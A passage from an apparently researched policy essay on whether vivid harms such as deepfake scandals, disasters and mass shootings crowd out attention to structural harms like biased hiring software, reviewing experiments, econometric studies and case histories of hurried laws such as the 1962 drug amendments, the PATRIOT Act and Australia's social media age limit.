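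Stories can also raise concern about slow harms. In *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, a meta-analysis of environmental messages, Choi, Chen and Guo (2025) found that stories increased perceived risk and intention to act, while the effect of statistics on attitudes depended more on the circumstances. Video strengthened the effect of stories on perceived risk. An advocate can therefore give a structural harm some of the advantages of a vivid one by finding a case that illustrates it.

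All these effects tend to be small. Across 1,149 studies of 30 choices in the design of persuasive messages, the typical average effect was a correlation of about 0.10. The option that worked better on average could easily work worse in the next study.

### Whether worry is a limited resource

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that growing concern about one danger reduces concern about others. If she is right, a deepfake scandal could lower public concern about biased decisions without anyone learning anything new about those decisions. Concern about climate change fell during the recession that began in 2008, which gave the idea some support.

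The Covid-19 pandemic was a much larger test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after about three months of lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the danger to respondents and their families, the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid. But the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% in the six months after.

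Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split between attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As worry about Covid and attention to it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They conclude that attention to threats may be limited, but that there is little evidence that worry is. Americans who worried more about Covid also tended to support climate policies more, whatever their politics.

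These studies followed real events and were not randomised experiments, so other things could have kept concern about climate change high. Evensen and colleagues mention the school climate strikes, the Australian wildfires and Britain's new target for emissions. They also suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. Biased algorithms are a newer issue and far less familiar to the public, so worry about them might be less stable. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, calls the wider evidence mixed, citing studies in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts.

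Attention and worry may also be linked. According to CU Boulder (2020), the psychologist Leaf Van Boven, who works there, and his colleagues found that directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even momentarily, made it seem more frightening and more worth reducing. A risk that people ignore should then seem less urgent, even if they would still call it serious in a survey. A legislator who hears nothing about hiring software for six months may still believe it is a problem but do nothing about it. This kind of displacement resembles the limited carrying capacity of Hilgartner and Bosk's arenas, and it could happen even if worry had no limit.

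### Small remedies and large ones

A popular, cheap rule might also reduce support for a more demanding one. The closest experiments concern climate change. Participants imagined they were policymakers deciding on a carbon tax. Some could only accept or reject the tax, while others could also choose a "nudge", a rule that would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. Among 201 participants, 70% chose the tax when it was the only option, and 55% did when the nudge was also available, even though they could choose both.

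In a further experiment with 802 people, the researchers described the tax as more painful and varied the topic of the nudge. Support for the tax fell from 45% to 26% when people were also offered the green energy nudge, but was 44% when the nudge was about retirement savings. So the nudge reduced support for the tax only when both addressed the same problem, which suggests people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once.

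It is an open question whether a ban on nudification apps and duties on hiring software address the same problem. Their supporters would say they deal with different harms, but politicians often present both as ways of "regulating AI", and a voter who thinks of AI as one problem may feel that the ban has dealt with it. If the carbon tax is a good guide, presenting both under one label risks reducing support for the duties on hiring software. A weak labelling duty for hiring software might reduce support for strong duties on the same software more than any ban on deepfakes would.

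The order of the decisions also affected support for the tax. In another of the experiments, 61% of participants supported it if they decided on it first, compared with 43% if they decided on the nudge first and 45% if they decided on both together. Support for the nudge was about the same in every case. A supporter of structural rules would therefore want a vote on them before one on the popular ban.

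The effect recurred across the six experiments but varied in strength. A direct repeat of the first experiment, with about 400 people, found a smaller drop in support for the tax, from 72% to 63%, which could have been chance. People also seem to have overestimated how much the nudge would do. Among participants told how little it would reduce emissions, 72% supported the tax, compared with 60% of those who decided on the nudge first without that information. By analogy, critics who kept pointing out how little the EU's ban does about hiring or credit might have protected the other duties without weakening the ban.

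### Stories of catastrophe and AI's present harms

The largest experiments on whether worry about one AI harm displaces worry about another test the common complaint that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on 10,800 people, with hypotheses registered in advance. The experiments recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

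The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, the second read about its present harms, the third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style uniform, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened.

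The table shows how ratings in the group that read about catastrophe differed from those in the control group. An asterisk marks a difference that stayed statistically significant after correcting for multiple hypothesis tests, and a dash marks a rating that Hoes and Gilardi do not report for that experiment.

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
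| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less concerned about present harms. In February the headlines made them more concerned, perhaps because a story about one danger made AI in general seem more dangerous. In the June experiment, people in every group rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, and about as serious if they happened.

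The only result that favours the distraction hypothesis is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The June experiment had more participants and did not reproduce it. Judging by the reported figures, the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely. The experiments differed, however. Half of the May participants were British, and each person rated one statement of each type, whereas in June they rated all of them.

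Hoes and Gilardi's results therefore make it unlikely that reading about catastrophe greatly reduces people's concern about present harms, at least for the few minutes such an experiment lasts. Hoes said in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense" of alertness to present ones. Months of front-page coverage might have a different effect.

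Their experiments bear less directly on the claim about vivid harms than their title may suggest. The present harms they asked about included misinformation and deepfakes as well as bias and lost jobs, so vivid and structural harms were grouped together. A direct test would show people news of a deepfake scandal and then measure their concern about biased decisions. Participants can also rate every harm nine out of ten, whereas a committee near a deadline cannot deal with every harm. In May, Hoes and Gilardi also asked about support for AI policies, but the main text of their article doesn't report the result.

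*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as human, treats their finding as evidence that concern about catastrophe doesn't distract individuals from other harms, but not as settling the question for institutions. Funding, expertise and regulators' time could still shift towards catastrophic risks while the public keeps worrying about all kinds of harm. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, whom the review cites, argue that influential governance agendas do make documented harms less visible.

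Structural harms can also raise public concern. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public pressure, and that concern about AI rises more when messages are about harms close to people's lives, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They tested such messages in practice. Lost jobs are a structural harm by the four checks, so closeness to one's own life may matter more than a named victim or a definite date. The researchers work for organisations with an interest in effective campaigns on AI, so they have reason both to look for messages that work and to want accurate results.

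### From citizens to lawmakers

Almost all the participants in these experiments were members of the public. Their reactions matter to lawmakers who want to be re-elected, but lawmakers also hear from staff, party leaders and lobbyists, and have more information than a survey gives. The best available evidence on people closer to power comes from the carbon tax experiments, where researchers repeated the test with 641 graduates of a public policy school, 54% of whom had held a job in which they influenced policy. Support for the tax was 76% among those who decided on it first and 59% among those who decided on the nudge first. The drop also appeared in the subgroup with policymaking experience, although their decisions were hypothetical and nobody was lobbying them.

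None of these experiments gave people a deadline. The lesson in the Save the Children experiment comes closest, since it made people think harder before they gave, but everyone had the same few minutes. None of the experiments asked participants to divide a fixed number of hours between a rule on a vivid harm and a rule on a structural one. To separate the explanations, researchers would at least have to vary independently whether participants had just read about a scandal and whether they had enough time to finish every rule. They would also have to make the two rules the same length, so that length could not explain the choice.

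Such an experiment would be hard to run on real legislators. Detecting an effect as small as Lee and Feeley's average of 0.05 takes about 3,100 participants, and testing whether a deadline strengthens it takes several times as many. Even if all 720 members of the European Parliament took part, the experiment would probably miss an effect of that size. A larger effect, like the one in the carbon tax experiments, would be easier to detect, but only if enough legislators agreed to take part and answered as they would vote.

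## Statistical studies of disasters, news coverage and deadlines

Researchers can rarely run experiments on legislators, but they can study decisions that officials have already made. Serious events tend to get both news coverage and government action, so a simple comparison can't show whether the coverage caused the action. Economists and political scientists therefore look for events or deadlines that change attention or time pressure for reasons unrelated to how serious a problem is.

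### Disasters that compete with other news

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a month after the Columbine massacre, a student wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta, and the American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, the networks had covered an Indian storm of similar size. Two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, and its victims received American relief. He made no declaration for the 1999 storm, and its victims received nothing from the US government.

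In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) studied news coverage and US relief for 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief in 19% of cases, and US television networks covered around 10%. The office can act only after an ambassador or another senior diplomat declares a disaster.

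The researchers needed something that could keep a disaster off the news without changing its severity. One candidate was the Olympic Games, whose dates are unrelated to foreign floods. The other was what they call news pressure, the number of minutes an evening broadcast gives to its top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after a disaster. On the day of O.J. Simpson's acquittal in 1995, those stories took up 16 and a half minutes of a half-hour programme. If equally severe disasters get less relief when there is more competing news, that news is the most likely reason.

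During the Olympics, a disaster was 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. It needed three times as many deaths as a disaster on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief. An extra 2.4 minutes of news time on the top three stories reduced a disaster's chance of coverage by 4 points and of relief by 3.

An earthquake that kills thousands will get relief with or without news coverage, and a minor landslide will get none either way, so Eisensee and Strömberg put the average effect of coverage at no more than about 16 points. For disasters that make the news only on a quiet day, they estimate an effect of 68 points, but the standard error is 25, so the true figure could be as low as about 18.

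Big news might also have reduced relief by distracting officials directly, rather than by crowding out coverage of disasters. To check this, the researchers left out the one-third of each year's disasters that had the highest news pressure, and the estimates stayed about as large, though less precise. The distinction hardly matters for the question of displacement, because in both cases an unrelated event reduced the help disaster victims received.

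They also compared types of disaster. The last column of the table shows how many people would have to die in each type of disaster, for each death in a volcanic eruption, for the two to have the same chance of television coverage, other things being equal.

| Type of disaster | Covered on television | Received US relief | Deaths needed to match one volcano death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 27% | 1 |
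| Earthquake | 33% | 21% | 2 |
| Storm | 14% | 17% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 22% | 674 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 12% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 30% | 2,395 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 13% | 38,920 |

The article's introduction gives a figure of 40,000 deaths for a drought, but its detailed results put droughts at 2,395, so the larger number seems to belong to food shortages. Both figures are rough. The calculation involves an exponential, so moving the food shortage estimate by one standard error would change the result about fivefold. The ranking, which puts sudden disasters at the top and slow ones near the bottom, is more believable than the exact ratios.

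Television almost ignored droughts, yet they received American relief in 30% of cases, slightly more often than volcanoes. Infestations, such as locust swarms, received it in 68%. These percentages are not adjusted for severity, and the average drought killed 18,657 people, compared with 853 for the average volcano. Even so, officials evidently can respond to slow harms that television neglects, perhaps because diplomats and aid specialists have their own sources of information. Coverage seems to influence decisions when the case for relief is borderline.

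Eisensee and Strömberg also looked for "disaster fatigue", in which one disaster makes people tired of hearing about the next, and found the opposite. A disaster was about 7 percentage points more likely to get coverage if the networks had covered one of the same type on another continent within the previous three days. Unrelated news, however, pushed disasters off the air. If AI scandals work in the same way, a deepfake scandal is more likely to displace unrelated business than to displace other AI harms.

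News outlets still favour sudden disasters, as they did in the era of network television. Fetzer and Garg (2025) studied 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. Foreign coverage rose after disasters, but much more for earthquakes, accidents and wildfires than for floods, droughts or extreme temperatures.

Still, relief decisions are small and quick. Until 2002, a disaster declaration, which one official could make, let the American mission spend up to $25,000 at first. A law needs many votes, and its supporters have to think about the next election.

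### What voters reward

Politicians might neglect disaster prevention because voters neglect it too. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in about 3,000 US counties from 1988 to 2004. It separated spending on relief, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning.

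Some counties always vote Republican or often suffer hurricanes, and some years are bad for the president's party everywhere. To account for these differences, the researchers compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings between elections. They could then test whether a county gave the president's party more votes than usual after receiving more money than usual.

Relief spending won votes for the president's party. An increase from $1 to $10 per person went with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending won no detectable votes, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in total. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

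The $15 could plausibly be anywhere from about $3 to $27, judging by the standard error they report, and it also depends on their assumption that a project loses 6% of its value each year. But even $3 would justify the spending.

When Healy and Malhotra divided the relief money by who received it, only payments to individuals won votes. Money for public needs after disasters, such as clearing debris, did not. Voters apparently rewarded money that went to them personally, and not simply a response to a dramatic event. So although a flood that never happens is an almost invisible harm, the earlier results seem to give critics of hurried AI rules less support than they first appear to. A ban on nudification apps and duties on hiring software pay nobody, so by this evidence neither would win many votes.

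Relief may not have caused all of the extra votes. Counties received about 1.8% more relief for each extra percentage point of the vote that the president's party had won there at the previous election. The researchers allowed for past votes, but the party may also have campaigned harder in the counties it favoured. They found a similar effect when they counted only the final year's spending, so there is no sign that voters gave special credit for help shortly before an election.

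### From shootings to gun laws

The research on mass shootings comes closer to the question about AI scandals because it covers legislation. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, collected 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from the fifty US states between 1990 and 2014. They counted 169 mass shootings, meaning incidents unrelated to gangs or other crime in which a gunman killed at least four people, most of them not his relatives.

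Because nobody can predict which state will have the next mass shooting, the researchers treated the shootings as random. They compared the change in a state's gun bills after a shooting with the change in other states over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of lasting differences between states and of national trends. As a check, they assigned imaginary shootings to states at random and found no effect.

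A mass shooting led to about 15% more gun bills in the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in the average state. Yet mass shootings caused only 0.13% of American gun deaths, most of which were suicides. By a rough estimate, one death in a mass shooting led to as many new bills as about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides. An hour of television news about guns after a shooting was associated with 13% more bills, but deadlier shootings also get more coverage, so it is hard to tell whether the coverage or the number of deaths mattered.

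An ordinary murder usually passes all four checks for vividness, as a mass shooting does, but legislators responded to the two very differently. Vividness therefore cannot be enough to get a harm onto the agenda. An event's rarity and the number of people it kills at once seem to matter more, though Luca and colleagues warn that victims of mass shootings and ordinary murders also differ in other ways. Lawmakers may treat single deepfake cases like ordinary murders and respond only when many victims come to light together.

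Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of enacted laws that loosened gun restrictions rose by about 115% in the year after a mass shooting. In a later example, Florida allowed teachers to carry guns in schools after the killings at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School. The researchers found no significant effect where Democrats were in control, and no significant overall increase in laws that tightened restrictions. Such laws did increase after shootings with ten or more deaths, but that result is based on only 11 cases.

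The events put guns on the agenda, but the majority's existing views determined what happened next. Organisation probably matters too, as Luca and colleagues note that supporters of gun rights were better organised than their opponents. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expects gun-control advocates to be better prepared in future, with specific policies to promote whenever the issue is in the news. This is close to Kingdon's advice to have a proposal ready.

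Many of these legislatures had to wait for their next session before they could act, so their extra bills didn't come from a last-minute rush. An event can affect legislation without a deadline. But the people hired to classify the laws agreed only 52% of the time, so the findings on tightening and loosening use 37% of the laws. The researchers also didn't examine whether the gun bills took time from other bills, so their results can't show displacement.

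Other research suggests that disasters don't necessarily increase lawmakers' support for stricter rules. The economist Matthew Kahn studied votes in Congress after five environmental disasters: Love Canal, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the gas leak at Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. On average, representatives were less likely to take the pro-environment side on bills connected with the disaster, though liberal members from the Northeast were more likely to. One possible reason is that disasters mainly affect which bills reach a vote, bringing forward controversial ones that would otherwise have stalled in committee.

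### An event without victims

All of those events harmed people, but the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 drew attention to AI without a disaster. It can therefore show which harms people raise when no particular victim is in the news.

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, followed Sweden's AI debate through opinion articles in leading newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. They found 318 that mentioned AI and kept the 74 that were mainly about it. Three academics judged whether each article's core argument concerned a short-term risk (31 articles), a long-term risk (11) or no risk (32). The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, and those on short-term risks increased much more than those on long-term ones.

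The researchers counted any concrete, present-day problem as a short-term risk, so the category is not the same as vivid harms. It includes racial bias in police facial recognition, which is mostly a structural harm. Many of the long-term articles were about AI threatening humanity's existence, which can make a vivid story. So the new attention did not go only to harms that are easy to picture. Academics wrote 31 of the articles, which may have helped, since specialists already had structural problems to write about.

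Politicians wrote 14 of the articles. None of those 14 discussed long-term risks, and most made no argument about risk at all. Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics were leading the Swedish debate and that the important decisions were being made in the EU. But politicians may have said more in parliament or in interviews. The study also has no comparison group. Articles in 2023 may have responded to the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, or to the negotiations on the EU AI Act, as much as to ChatGPT.

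### Deadlines without a scandal

Deadlines are easier to study when they recur regularly, regardless of the news. The best-known research is on drug approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 1992 the agency has collected fees from drug companies in return for faster decisions. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90% of applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. No law requires it to meet these targets, but the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

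Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They concluded that the drugs approved near the deadline more often had safety problems later (Harvard News Office, 2008). Some left the market, and others needed new labels or manufacturing changes.

FDA staff objected that the agency could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency's drug centre, added that it approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, there would be few other drugs to compare them with, and those few might be unusual.

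Carpenter admitted some mistakes, including four or five missing "black box" warnings, the FDA's most serious kind, but said the agency's own records had errors too. In the corrected figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later received a black box warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14% and 3%, so the correction reduced the difference from nearly fivefold to threefold.

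That is about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so the result depends on a small number of cases. If the researchers had put three of the 13 in the wrong group, the correct rates would be about 12% and 6%, a considerably smaller gap. In the corrected data, only 28% of the drugs count as approved near a deadline, far from the "vast majority" that Throckmorton described, so the two sides must have defined "near" differently.

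Another possible explanation is that drugs that raise difficult questions take longer to review, so more of them would reach the deadline undecided, and they might cause more problems later even if nobody hurried. Some of the hardest cases should run past the deadline, though, and those drugs are in the comparison group, which had fewer problems. But the published totals combine drugs approved early with those approved late, so this explanation remains possible.

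Research on government purchasing supports the idea that hurry lowers quality. Many US federal agencies lose any money left unspent at the end of the financial year. The economists Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney found that agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the year as in an average week. The information technology projects they bought then later received substantially lower quality ratings. The Justice Department could carry unspent technology money into the next year, and its year-end projects showed no such fall in quality. This makes it less likely that projects bought in September are worse for reasons unrelated to the deadline.

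The deadlines led to more drug approvals and contracts just before the date, and made some of those decisions worse. A deadline might similarly help a structural rule that has been stuck for years by forcing lawmakers to decide, but the rule could then have loose definitions or duties that nobody can enforce. A rushed ban on nudification apps could have the same faults.

Neither study can show whether hurried officials favour vivid harms over structural ones. FDA reviewers had to rule on whatever drug a company submitted, so they did not choose between the two. The side effects they missed may offer a faint parallel, because a rare side effect may, like hiring bias, become visible only across thousands of cases. A rushed reviewer might overlook such an effect more easily than a reaction that makes a trial patient collapse. But the studies count only the problems that emerged after approval,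 so they can't compare the two kinds of side effect.

### Which finding is stronger

The finding that events move attention is the much stronger of the two. Eisensee and Strömberg studied thousands of disasters using a source of variation unrelated to their severity, and the research on shootings supports the same finding with a different method and a different kind of official. The evidence is weaker for each later step. Attention changes the number of bills introduced and relief decisions that could go either way, but its effect on enacted laws depends on who is in power.

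There is fairly good evidence that deadlines make hurried decisions worse. No study described here tests whether they change which kinds of harm officials address. They could, but the idea rests on reasoning, such as the worked example of lawmakers with limited hours, not measurement.

American state legislatures could provide a test because many end their sessions on different dates. A national deepfake scandal would reach some in their last week and others with months to go, and the timing would be close to accidental. Researchers could then check whether the legislatures in their last week passed deepfake bans but dropped more of their bills on hiring software than the others did.

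Such a test would need many scandals, and enough states with both kinds of bill pending at the time. Even with 25 years of data and 169 shootings, Luca and colleagues got imprecise estimates for laws that tightened gun control.

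## Technology laws passed after past crises

Studying individual laws gives a better idea of what hurried legislation contains and how long it lasts than counting bills and relief payments does. The six laws considered here, four American and two Australian, deal with medicines, online pornography, surveillance, privacy, violent video and children's use of social media. Each was passed after an alarm, under a deadline or both.

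These six laws are not a random sample. All are well known, and they are useful to compare mainly because their outcomes differed so much. The sample leaves out bills that legislatures abandoned after a scandal, and it has no laws passed slowly on the same subjects, which would be the right baseline. Six is also too few to estimate a rate. Two of the six set up lasting general regimes, but even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 78%. The cases can still show that an outcome is possible, and sometimes why it happened.

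| Law | What happened | Time taken | Harm it named | Duties that bear on structural harms | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug amendments, 1962 | Thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad | About 3 months from the first big US news story, after 3 years of hearings | Unsafe and ineffective drugs | Proof that drugs work, reports of side effects, factory inspections | Still the basis of US drug approval |
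| Communications Decency Act, 1996 | Alarm about pornography online | About a year from the first proposal | Minors seeing sexual material | None | Main bans struck down in 1997; a legal shield for websites survives |
| USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | The attacks of 11 September | 45 days | Terrorism | Banks must check customers and look for money laundering | Most surveillance powers became permanent; some lapsed in 2020 |
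| California Consumer Privacy Act, 2018 | A stricter privacy measure was about to go to voters | 7 days from the rewritten bill | Collection and sale of personal data | Rights to see data, delete it and stop its sale | Voters widened it in 2020 |
| Australian law on violent material, 2019 | A gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed part of the attack | 20 days | Videos of murder, terrorism, torture, rape and kidnapping | None beyond reporting and removal | Still in force |
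| Australian social media age limit, 2024 | A campaign by parents and newspapers, with an election near | 8 days from introduction | Damage to under-16s | Platforms must take reasonable steps to keep under-16s off | In force since December 2025 |

### Drug testing after thalidomide

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in Europe, Canada and elsewhere gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. Thousands of their children were born with missing or shortened limbs. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, refused to approve it because the evidence of its safety was insufficient. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* reports that the company had already sent the drug to 1,200 American doctors, and links 17 American births to it. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that about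 20,000 American patients took it by 1962.

The thalidomide story reached the front pages of American newspapers in July 1962. Both houses of Congress passed the drug amendments unanimously on 2 October, and President Kennedy signed them eight days later.

Congress went beyond the safety problem raised by the scandal and required manufacturers to prove, through well-controlled studies, that their drugs worked. It gave the FDA power to set manufacturing standards, ordered regular factory inspections, and moved control of prescription drug advertising from the Federal Trade Commission to the FDA. It also ordered a review of drugs that the FDA had approved for safety alone since 1938. Government contractors worked on that review through the 1960s, according to the Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States Part II* (2024).

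A drug that does nothing is a structural harm by the four checks. A patient who recovers slowly can't tell whether the pills were useless. That becomes clear only when somebody compares many people who took the drug with many who did not.

The law was broad because of work that began long before the scandal. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on high drug prices and extravagant advertising since 1959, and he had a bill. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy, explains that the bill lacked support until thalidomide. Kefauver then reintroduced it with provisions that FDA staff had drafted to prevent a similar disaster. Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict this, although Kefauver's finished bill had also been available in the years when nothing happened.

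Kefauver also lost most of the provisions meant to increase price competition before the bill passed. Fifty years later, Greene and Podolsky wrote in *Reform, Regulation, and Pharmaceuticals* that many of the issues those provisions covered were still unresolved. High prices are a structural harm, but the thalidomide scandal doesn't seem to have pushed them out of the bill, because opponents in the Senate had already weakened it in June 1962, a month before the press took up the story. The scandal over injured babies helped the rules on testing but not those on prices, and without it Kefauver would probably have got no law at all.

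Critics of the 1962 law usually complain that it was too demanding. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated that the cost of complying sharply reduced the number of new drugs. By his calculation, patients lost far more from effective drugs that never arrived than they saved on useless ones, and the net effect was like a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the amendments a prime example of "crisis-driven regulatory panic", partly because they increased reliance on animal tests, although thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats or mice. The FDA regards the system as a gold standard, but the system is also the source of its powers. By contrast, critics of hurried AI rules usually complain that the rules are too narrow.

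### A privacy law written to avoid a vote

California's privacy law passed three months after news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, but there were no victims in the news comparable to thalidomide's. The law began as a ballot measure. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, paid for the drafting of a strict privacy law and collected more than 600,000 signatures to put it to the state's voters in November 2018. He offered to withdraw it if the legislature passed something acceptable first, and the last day to withdraw it was 28 June.

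California legislators replaced the text of an existing bill on internet providers on 21 June and passed it unanimously on 28 June, and the governor signed it that day. The law gave Californians the right to know what data a company holds about them, to have it deleted and to stop its sale. These rights impose general duties on thousands of businesses and address a harm not caused by any one event or party.

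The haste caused mistakes, and the legislature passed a bill of corrections within three months. But the law has lasted, and in 2020 voters approved a second measure from Mactaggart that extended it and created a state privacy agency. The agency has since written rules on automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending, and businesses must comply from January 2027. A law written in a week therefore eventually led to duties on the kind of software that critics say hurried lawmakers ignore.

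The deadline helped because missing it would have left technology companies facing a ballot measure they feared more than the bill, though they disliked both. The measure would have let consumers sue over a wider range of violations, and a law passed by voters is much harder for legislators to amend. Opponents of regulation therefore had a reason to let a general law through quickly. Missing the EU's deadline in 2026 would also have brought in stricter rules, but there opponents could ask for a delay. In both cases the deadline favoured whatever compromise people preferred to the rules that would otherwise follow, and in California that compromise happened to be a structural law.

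### Rules with a single target

In early 1995, Senator James Exon of Nebraska proposed a ban on indecent material online. Before the vote, he invited his colleagues to look through a blue folder of pornographic pictures printed from the internet, offering them immediate evidence of the harm. The Communications Decency Act became law a year later as part of a much larger telecommunications bill, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union (1997)*. Anyone who posted "indecent" or "patently offensive" material that a minor could see risked up to two years in jail, a fine of $250,000 or both, according to the ACLU, the civil liberties group that challenged the law in court.

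The Supreme Court struck down the central bans in June 1997, less than 17 months after President Clinton signed them. Media Coalition, an American free speech association, says the Court did so because the bans were blanket restrictions on speech that the constitution protects.

Section 230 of the same act, which members of the House had added, survived. It protects websites from most legal liability for what their users post. It has shaped the internet more than almost any other American law, and no vivid harm prompted it. The ban on indecency also did not displace structural legislation, because the telecommunications bill that carried it rewrote the rules of competition for telephone and cable companies. The bill's supporters had good reason to accept a popular clause on pornography if it won votes for the rest.

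Australia's 2019 law on violent videos is a clear example of a narrow rule written in haste. The Christchurch gunman's video spread quickly across social media on 15 March. Parliament received a bill on 3 April and passed it on 4 April, its last sitting day before an election, without a committee inquiry. Companies that host videos of extreme violence made by the perpetrators must remove them quickly, and must tell the police if the events took place in Australia. A company that fails to remove them can be fined up to 10% of its annual turnover. The law doesn't cover the systems that recommend such videos or the online communities that encourage attackers. The shock and the deadline came together, so we can't tell from this case which of them made the law narrow.

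Australia's social media age limit is harder to classify. The government introduced its bill on 21 November 2024, gave the public about a day to comment, and received some 15,000 submissions. Parliament passed it by the 29th. No single event prompted the law, although bereaved parents were prominent in the campaign. The harm it targets, slow damage to young people's mental health, is structural by the four checks. More than 140 academics and other experts had signed a letter opposing an age limit as too blunt. The law sets a single minimum age of 16 and leaves the platforms' design unchanged for older users. Lawmakers in a hurry therefore did address a structural harm, but with a remedy that was easy to explain.

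About a week before it introduced the bill, the government had promised a broader "digital duty of care", which would make platforms responsible for reducing foreseeable harms across their services. A year later it was still consulting on the proposal. Such a duty takes longer to draft than an age limit, so it might well have missed the deadline anyway. Within days of introducing the age limit, the government also dropped a bill on misinformation, but that was because it lacked the votes in the Senate. The rush also helped other structural measures pass. The Senate passed more than 30 bills on 28 November, including one that requires companies to disclose in their privacy policies, from 10 December 2026, when software makes decisions that significantly affect people. The protection is weak, but it is a structural rule on automated decisions, and it passed within hours of the age limit.

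Preparation may explain the difference between broad and narrow laws better than speed does. California's general privacy law took a week, while the narrower Communications Decency Act took a year. Kefauver and Mactaggart each had a full text, years of argument or a great deal of money behind them before the chance to pass a law came. The Australian ministers of 2019 had three weeks to prepare. With so few cases, other differences, such as how strongly an industry opposes a rule, could matter just as much.

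### Emergency powers with an expiry date

The PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Although it responded to a vivid event, the law was broad. It made it easier for investigators to tap telephones, search homes without immediate notice and obtain business records, and many of these powers extended beyond terrorism. It also required banks to verify their customers' identities. Once more, much of the material predated the crisis, since the Justice Department had asked for some of the powers in the 1990s.

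The Patriot Act's breadth gives little comfort to people who worry about structural harms. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was using the act's business records section to collect the telephone records of millions of Americans. The harm from a secret database of calls is structural, because it doesn't fall on a particular day or a single victim. The September 11 attacks, a vivid event, helped to create this harm, which is worse than distracting lawmakers from it.

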